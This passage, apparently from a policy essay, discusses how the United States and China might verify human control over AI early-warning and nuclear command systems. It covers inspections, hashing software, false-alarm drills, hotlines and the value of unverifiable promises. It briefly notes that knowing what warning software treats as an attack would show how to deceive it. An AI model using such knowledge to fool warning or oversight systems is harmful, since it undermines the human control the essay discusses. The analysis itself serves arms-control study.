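| What makes it report an attack? | The code, the trained model and its test results | How to fake an attack or hide a real one |
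| Can officers reject its advice? | Their orders, and records of drills with false alarms | How fast crews react and what fools them |

The wiring is probably the easiest to show. If no cable or radio link connects the warning computer to the launch network, and an officer has to read a screen and pick up a telephone, inspectors can see that without reading any code. But they would have confirmed this at only one centre. The Soviet reserve command post was in a separate bunker, and a Chinese equivalent could be anywhere. To rule one out, inspectors would need a list of China's command posts, which Beijing would be very reluctant to give to a country that might want to kill its leaders.

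Inspectors could check that the program has not changed, without copying it, by comparing its hash at each visit. A hash is a short code calculated from the program, and changing a single character of the program changes it. The comparison would not show what the program does. To learn that, someone would have to examine the program at least once, and anyone who knew what it treated as an attack would have a good idea of how to deceive it.

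Even full access to the computers would not establish whether the officers had a real choice. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time an AI system prompts a person to approve a strike, it is too late for that person to exercise control. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes a similar point about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the false alarm of 1983. He had one alarm to consider and knew that the system was new. An officer working with modern AI might face dozens of alerts at once, each with a high confidence score.

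Inspectors could test for this by adding, say, 20 false alarms to drills. If crews accepted all 20, the software would in effect be deciding, regardless of the rules. If crews rejected 18, that would be encouraging, but with so small a sample the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Crews who knew foreigners were watching might also be more sceptical than usual.

China would surely want the same access in return. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said AI was "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He would be very unlikely to let Chinese officers study the software or watch his crews make mistakes. Talks on full inspections would probably fail over access before anyone had to solve the technical problems.

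### Partial measures

The arrangements made in 2026 are much more modest. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) judges them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they have no means of verification or enforcement. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation.

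Saalman proposes starting with public information. Technical papers, industry reports and the press describe AI functions, such as predicting failures or recognising targets, in much the same terms for China, India and the United States. Officials could compare these functions and discuss where a person has control in each, without first agreeing on doctrine. This would mainly make it harder for analysts to fill gaps in their knowledge with a high estimate, because they would have to name the function that worried them.

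The objection is that these sources cover missiles, drones and satellites much better than command posts. Saalman herself writes that the two countries' different levels of openness make it hard to tell at which stages of a nuclear decision humans would be in control. A long list of Chinese AI functions could even raise American estimates of China's AI use if readers mistook research for working systems.

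Shared definitions would address the same part of the argument. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) sets out terms as each team understands them. An American analyst could use it to avoid reading too much into a Chinese phrase. Progress is slow. The teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Each team also has its own parallel glossary, so the two may record a disagreement without resolving it.

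In September 2026 two participants in those talks published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" is, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. Kimball also complains about the lack of agreed definitions. A shared definition would make it harder to pass off a trigger set in advance as human control. But both governments may find vague wording useful, and having a definition would not show whether either government followed it.

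AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) also describes proposed limits on what AI may do. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems on its own. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or important infrastructure. In war games, teams that feared their launch orders would not get through often delegated or automated the launch decision. Limiting AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command could reduce that fear, which is probably a stronger motive for automation than the wish to match China.

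It would not weaken that motive much, though. Under Sisson's rule, a human could still order the attack, so each side's command system would be just as vulnerable to a deliberate one. The rule would mostly prevent accidents, and the victim of an attack might not be able to tell whether a person or a program had started it.

Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that a strange operation was accidental or still under investigation. This would do little to settle American doubts about what China has installed, but it could stop one side from reacting to a malfunction as if it were an attack. The incident channel agreed in September has a similar purpose.

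Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such lines work. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days, far longer than a missile's flight. The channel might be more useful in peacetime. Each government could report faults in its own systems after they occurred, and the other could learn something about its rival's use of AI, but neither would be obliged to report embarrassing faults.

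Perry World House is looking for further measures that Beijing might accept. Its project is too new to have weakened the argument for matching China, but its organisers have answered two common objections to agreements on AI. They argue that an agreement would stay relevant for years even if the technology changes quickly, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. They also argue that agreements are possible even if private companies develop most of the technology, because commercial standards and tests are already partly public and governments could refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

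The reply about speed is convincing for the rules but less so for compliance. A ban on connecting warning software to launch equipment would make as much sense in 2030 as it does today, but a government could break it in an afternoon. The point about public standards is more promising. Both governments could say which published tests their warning software has to pass, which would reveal little about the software. Such a statement from China would be some evidence that Beijing was being careful, though Americans would still have to take its word that the software had passed.

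AsiaOne reports that neither government has yet publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals. China's foreign ministry handles AI and nuclear weapons in the same department, while in Washington several agencies handle AI, so Chinese officials may not know whom to talk to.

### Promises that nobody can check

Sceptics think vague promises may be worse than none. The Irregular Warfare Center writes that Beijing "is building the capabilities while declining to define the limits". On this view, China gets credit for restraint without giving anything up. And once it has made a promise, Americans will examine every later statement for signs that it is backing out.

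Arithmetic supports part of this worry. Suppose again that officials see a 15% chance that China has an automated system. Suppose also that a government with such a system would promise human control 80% of the time, and a government without one would do so 95% of the time. If Beijing makes the promise, the officials should lower their estimate only to 13%. If it refuses, they should raise it to 41%. Because either kind of government would probably make the promise, hearing it should reassure officials much less than a refusal should alarm them.

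The 2025 white paper's omission of nuclear weapons was not a refusal, since governments leave things out of documents for many reasons. If a government with an automated system would omit nuclear weapons from such a passage 60% of the time, and one without would omit them 50% of the time, the omission should raise the estimated probability that China has such a system only from 15% to about 17%. An American official who treated the omission as a broken promise would be reading far too much into it.

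AI Frontiers argues that Xi also has a personal reason to keep the promise, because an automatic system would take away some of his sole authority to order a launch.

A promise can also restrain the government that makes it. An American official who wanted to copy a suspected Chinese dead hand would have to persuade the president to abandon the 2022 pledge, probably in public, and allies who made the same pledge would object. The pledge therefore makes copying less likely even if nobody in Washington believes Beijing. It would not slow purchases of warning software, which it allows.

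In June 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed that their countries would not aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Neither side could verify this, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. The agreement probably reassured few military planners, but it does not seem to have made either side more suspicious or led either to build anything in response. The stakes were lower than they would be with a suspected dead hand, because a missile without a target still needs a human order to launch.

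Washington and Beijing could at least keep their wording consistent. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a relationship of "strategic stability". Repeating the 2024 sentence exactly in that plan would give analysts less reason to wonder whether Xi still meant it. The plan could also require a person to take part in carrying out the order to use nuclear weapons, which would rule out an automatic trigger that a leader could switch on in advance.
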